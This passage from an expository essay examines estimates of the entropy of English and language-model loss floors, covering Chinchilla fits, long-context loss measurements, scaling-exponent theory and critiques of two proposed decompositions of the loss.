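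The correction makes Chinchilla appear closer to the floor. For its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula gives a gap of 0.227 nats per token, and the corrected formula gives 0.157, almost a third less.

Even a better curve-fitting program leaves some ambiguity in the extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed an algorithm that finds the full range of predictions from curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. On an artificial data set, they found two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the scale of the data, one implied 74.6 times as much computation as the other for the same loss. On four sets of real training runs, the implied computation differed by factors of 14 to 146 among curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. These differences arose partly because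 the standard procedure had not found the best fit.

The formula is also an assumption. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that links the effects of model size and data. Both fitted one large set of runs almost perfectly, with R² of 0.995 and 0.998, but the linked formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models. Several other formulas exist, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes, and each can imply a different floor.

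Even if someone knew exactly where the loss of a given type of model would level off, that value could still be above the entropy. It would include any error that more parameters and data don't remove, such as the loss on encrypted messages.

In Henighan and colleagues' experiments with mathematics, each question has one correct answer, so the conditional entropy of the answer is zero. But on problems harder than those in training, the fitted floor was 0.28 nats per token when they extrapolated in model size and 0.14 when they extrapolated in computation, so neither floor can be the entropy. The models had most likely not learned a method that works on harder problems, which more parameters alone would not fix.

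### Ten thousand characters of context

In Shannon's game, language models can use far more context than a person can keep in mind. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) measured the average log loss of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at every position in long texts. For 30,000 texts from the web, the loss was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters and was still falling at about 10,000. The losses of three models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The fourth model, which the researchers trained on much less data, did somewhat worse but showed the same trend.

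The fall is much slower than the early part of the curve would suggest under Hilberg's conjecture. It also depends on the kind of text. Wikipedia articles behaved much like other web pages, but poetry had a higher loss and seemed to reach a plateau.

As the context grew, the model more often gave nearly all the probability to a single next token. This accounted for about half of the fall in its average uncertainty. The rest came from a small, general reduction in uncertainty about the other tokens.

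A falling loss doesn't prove that the true conditional entropy is falling, because the loss also includes the gap between the model and a perfect predictor. A perfect predictor might recognise an author's style after 500 characters, while a real model needs 5,000. Scheibner and colleagues therefore looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted pairs of characters a given distance apart and calculated the mutual information between them. On the web texts, it fell only as the distance to the power −0.12, and it was still measurable at distances of thousands of characters. This confirms that distant parts of a text are related, but not that the distant part helps someone who has already read everything in between, since both may depend on the same topic.

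Their data also provide a partial test for a gap. If a model had the true probabilities, its average uncertainty, calculated from its own forecasts, would equal its average log loss. For the largest model, Qwen3 8B, the uncertainty was consistently lower than the log loss, so the model was overconfident and must have a gap. For the other three, the two values agreed closely with long contexts. A model with a small gap would show this agreement, but so would a marginal predictor with the correct frequencies, so the agreement is weak evidence that their gaps are small.

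The models were also trained on different text from the test set. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, point out that such losses needn't converge to the entropy of the training data. They needn't converge to that of the test texts either, unless the model can infer the kind of text from the context. Some test texts may also have been in the training data, which would make the loss too low. Scheibner and colleagues included dated news articles to check for this and report a similar trend across their collections, but they leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training.

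*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) explains that we still don't know whether the entropy of text eventually reaches zero. Tanaka-Ishii counted how often strings of each length recur in novels, and used the counts to estimate how a block's entropy grows with its length. A power of the length fitted reasonably well, but a power of its logarithm often fitted as well or better. The two formulas imply very different behaviour for endless text, but we can't reliably tell which is right from finite books.

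Tanaka-Ishii then compared the novels with GPT-written texts of the same length. The growth exponents of the human texts were stable, while those of the GPT texts changed systematically with model size. This is evidence of a gap, because a model with zero KL divergence would produce text with the same statistics as the original. But we can't calculate the gap in log loss from the size of the difference. Some of the difference may also come from the further training that chat models receive after learning to predict text, or from the way a program samples from their forecasts, which affects how repetitive the text is.

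### Predicting how fast the gap closes

Even if the floor is unknown, it may be possible to predict how quickly models approach it. Cagnetta and colleagues do this using how fast a text collection's conditional entropy falls as the context grows, and how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. They assume that the conditional entropy with n tokens of context exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to n^−γ, and that the correlation between tokens n apart is proportional to n^−β.

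With P training tokens, the random error in an estimated correlation is about 1/√P. A network can therefore detect dependence only up to a distance n* at which the correlation is about as large as this error:

n*^−β = P^−½, so n* = P^(1/(2β)).

If the network makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the conditional entropy with n* tokens of context. Its excess over the limit is then proportional to n*^−γ, which gives

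excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured β by counting pairs of tokens and γ from the losses of trained networks at each context length.

| Text collection | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Extra data to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 40 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 140 times |

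For the coin of unknown bias, doubling the data halved the gap. The gap shrinks much more slowly for text because, in this theory, each improvement requires the network to detect weaker dependence over a longer distance.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks from scratch on samples of different sizes, and the losses fell at about the rates the theory predicts, even though its formula has no parameters fitted to the learning curves. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths will coincide after rescaling, and they nearly did.

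The exponents are also consistent with the long-range information that Chen and colleagues measured. If the excess conditional entropy falls as n^−γ, the mutual information between two neighbouring blocks of n tokens grows as n^(1−γ). The growth exponents are then 0.675 and 0.735, within the range of 0.6 to 0.83 that they found using other texts and a different calculation.

However, the tests covered only short distances. Even with the most data, n* was a few tens of tokens, so the tests provide little evidence about distances of thousands of characters, as in Scheibner and colleagues' experiment. The correlations in WikiText followed two different power laws, and the prediction uses the one for distances up to about 32 tokens. The researchers also fitted γ to the losses without subtracting a floor, so γ doesn't help to estimate one. In some artificial languages, a different type of network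 learns faster than the predicted rate, so that rate isn't a limit for every learner.

### Two attempts to explain the loss

A lower bound on the entropy of text would show how much models could still improve. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) calculate an entropy that might seem to be such a bound. They asked a language model to divide each story into at most K coherent parts, then divide each part again until only single tokens or very short phrases remained. This produced a tree of nested passages for each story. They compared these trees with random ones, in which every way of dividing a passage into K parts, some possibly empty, is equally likely.

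For a random sample of 50 stories from Reddit, K = 4 best matched the sizes of the parts. Random trees with K = 4 have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the log loss of 2.56 that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had on the full set of 925 stories. Children's stories had a smaller K and a lower loss, while poetry had the largest K and the highest loss. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical organisation of a text accounts for much of its entropy.

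The match is striking, but the conclusion is hard to accept. If a fixed procedure derives the tree from the text, the entropy of the text equals the entropy of the tree plus that of the words given the tree. A tree entropy of 2.5 nats per token would leave at most 0.06 for the choice of words. But the tree records only where the divisions fall, and many different stories could have the same divisions. The entropy of real trees must therefore be far below that of the random ones, even though the sizes of their parts are similar. The 2.5 nats can't serve as a lower bound on the entropy of text. Zhong and colleagues also warn that their figure is sensitive to how the smallest passages divide.

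Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, divide the loss differently. For every token in a text, they note its rank in the model's forecast, which is the number of guesses it would take in Shannon's game. They then split the average log loss exactly into three parts:

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence.

Error-entropy is the entropy of the ranks. Self-alignment and confidence both depend on the typical probability the model gives to a correct token of each rank. Self-alignment is the KL divergence between how often each rank occurs and these probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Confidence is the logarithm of their sum before rescaling.

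Yan and colleagues evaluated 32 models of very different sizes on three text collections and claim that only error-entropy follows a power law. They argue that the total loss falls more slowly than a power law at large sizes because error-entropy makes up about 90% of the loss in small models but less in large ones. With all the models pooled, a power law fitted error-entropy slightly better than the total loss; on web text, for example, R² was 0.90 for error-entropy and 0.87 for the total loss. Within two of the three model families, though, a power law fitted the total loss on web text better.

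Shannon's argument shows that the claim can't hold without limit. Error-entropy is his upper bound with a neural network as the guesser, so it can't fall below H(Y|X) and must level off if text has any irreducible uncertainty. A positive floor could also be a simpler explanation for the slowdown, because a loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches one. Yan and colleagues fitted only power laws without a constant term, so their comparison doesn't test this explanation.

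### How much a small gap matters

A floor for text applies to one corpus, one tokeniser and one context length. The tokeniser that Scheibner and colleagues used for one of their models averages 4.79 characters per token on web text and 3.93 on poetry, so a loss of 3 nats per token is 0.90 bits per character on web text and 1.10 on poetry. Comparing the Chinchilla constant with the loss of a model that uses a different tokeniser and test data is meaningless unless both are converted to bits per character, and the conversion does not remove the difference between the corpora.

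Context length affects the floor on the usual training loss because that loss is averaged over all positions in a window, including the first few, where the model has little context. A longer window lowers the floor even if the text and the tokeniser stay the same. Fitted constants from models with different windows therefore estimate different quantities.

Small gaps per token also add up. A gap of 0.05 nats per token gives a KL divergence of 50 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens. A typical real text is then about e^50 times as probable under the true distribution as under the model, so an ideal judge could nearly always tell real texts from ones the model generated.

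How much the gap matters for a model's abilities depends on which tokens it comes from. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard yes-or-no question and the rest are ordinary prose. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.693 nats on that token, and a model that always gives the right answer a probability of one has zero loss. Averaged over the text, the difference is 0.0007 nats per token. The standard error of the re-estimated Chinchilla constant is about 40 times as large, so the distance to the fitted floor is too uncertain to show whether a model has learned to answer such questions. Slightly better predictions of punctuation, which would matter far less, could also lower the loss by 0.0007 nats per token.
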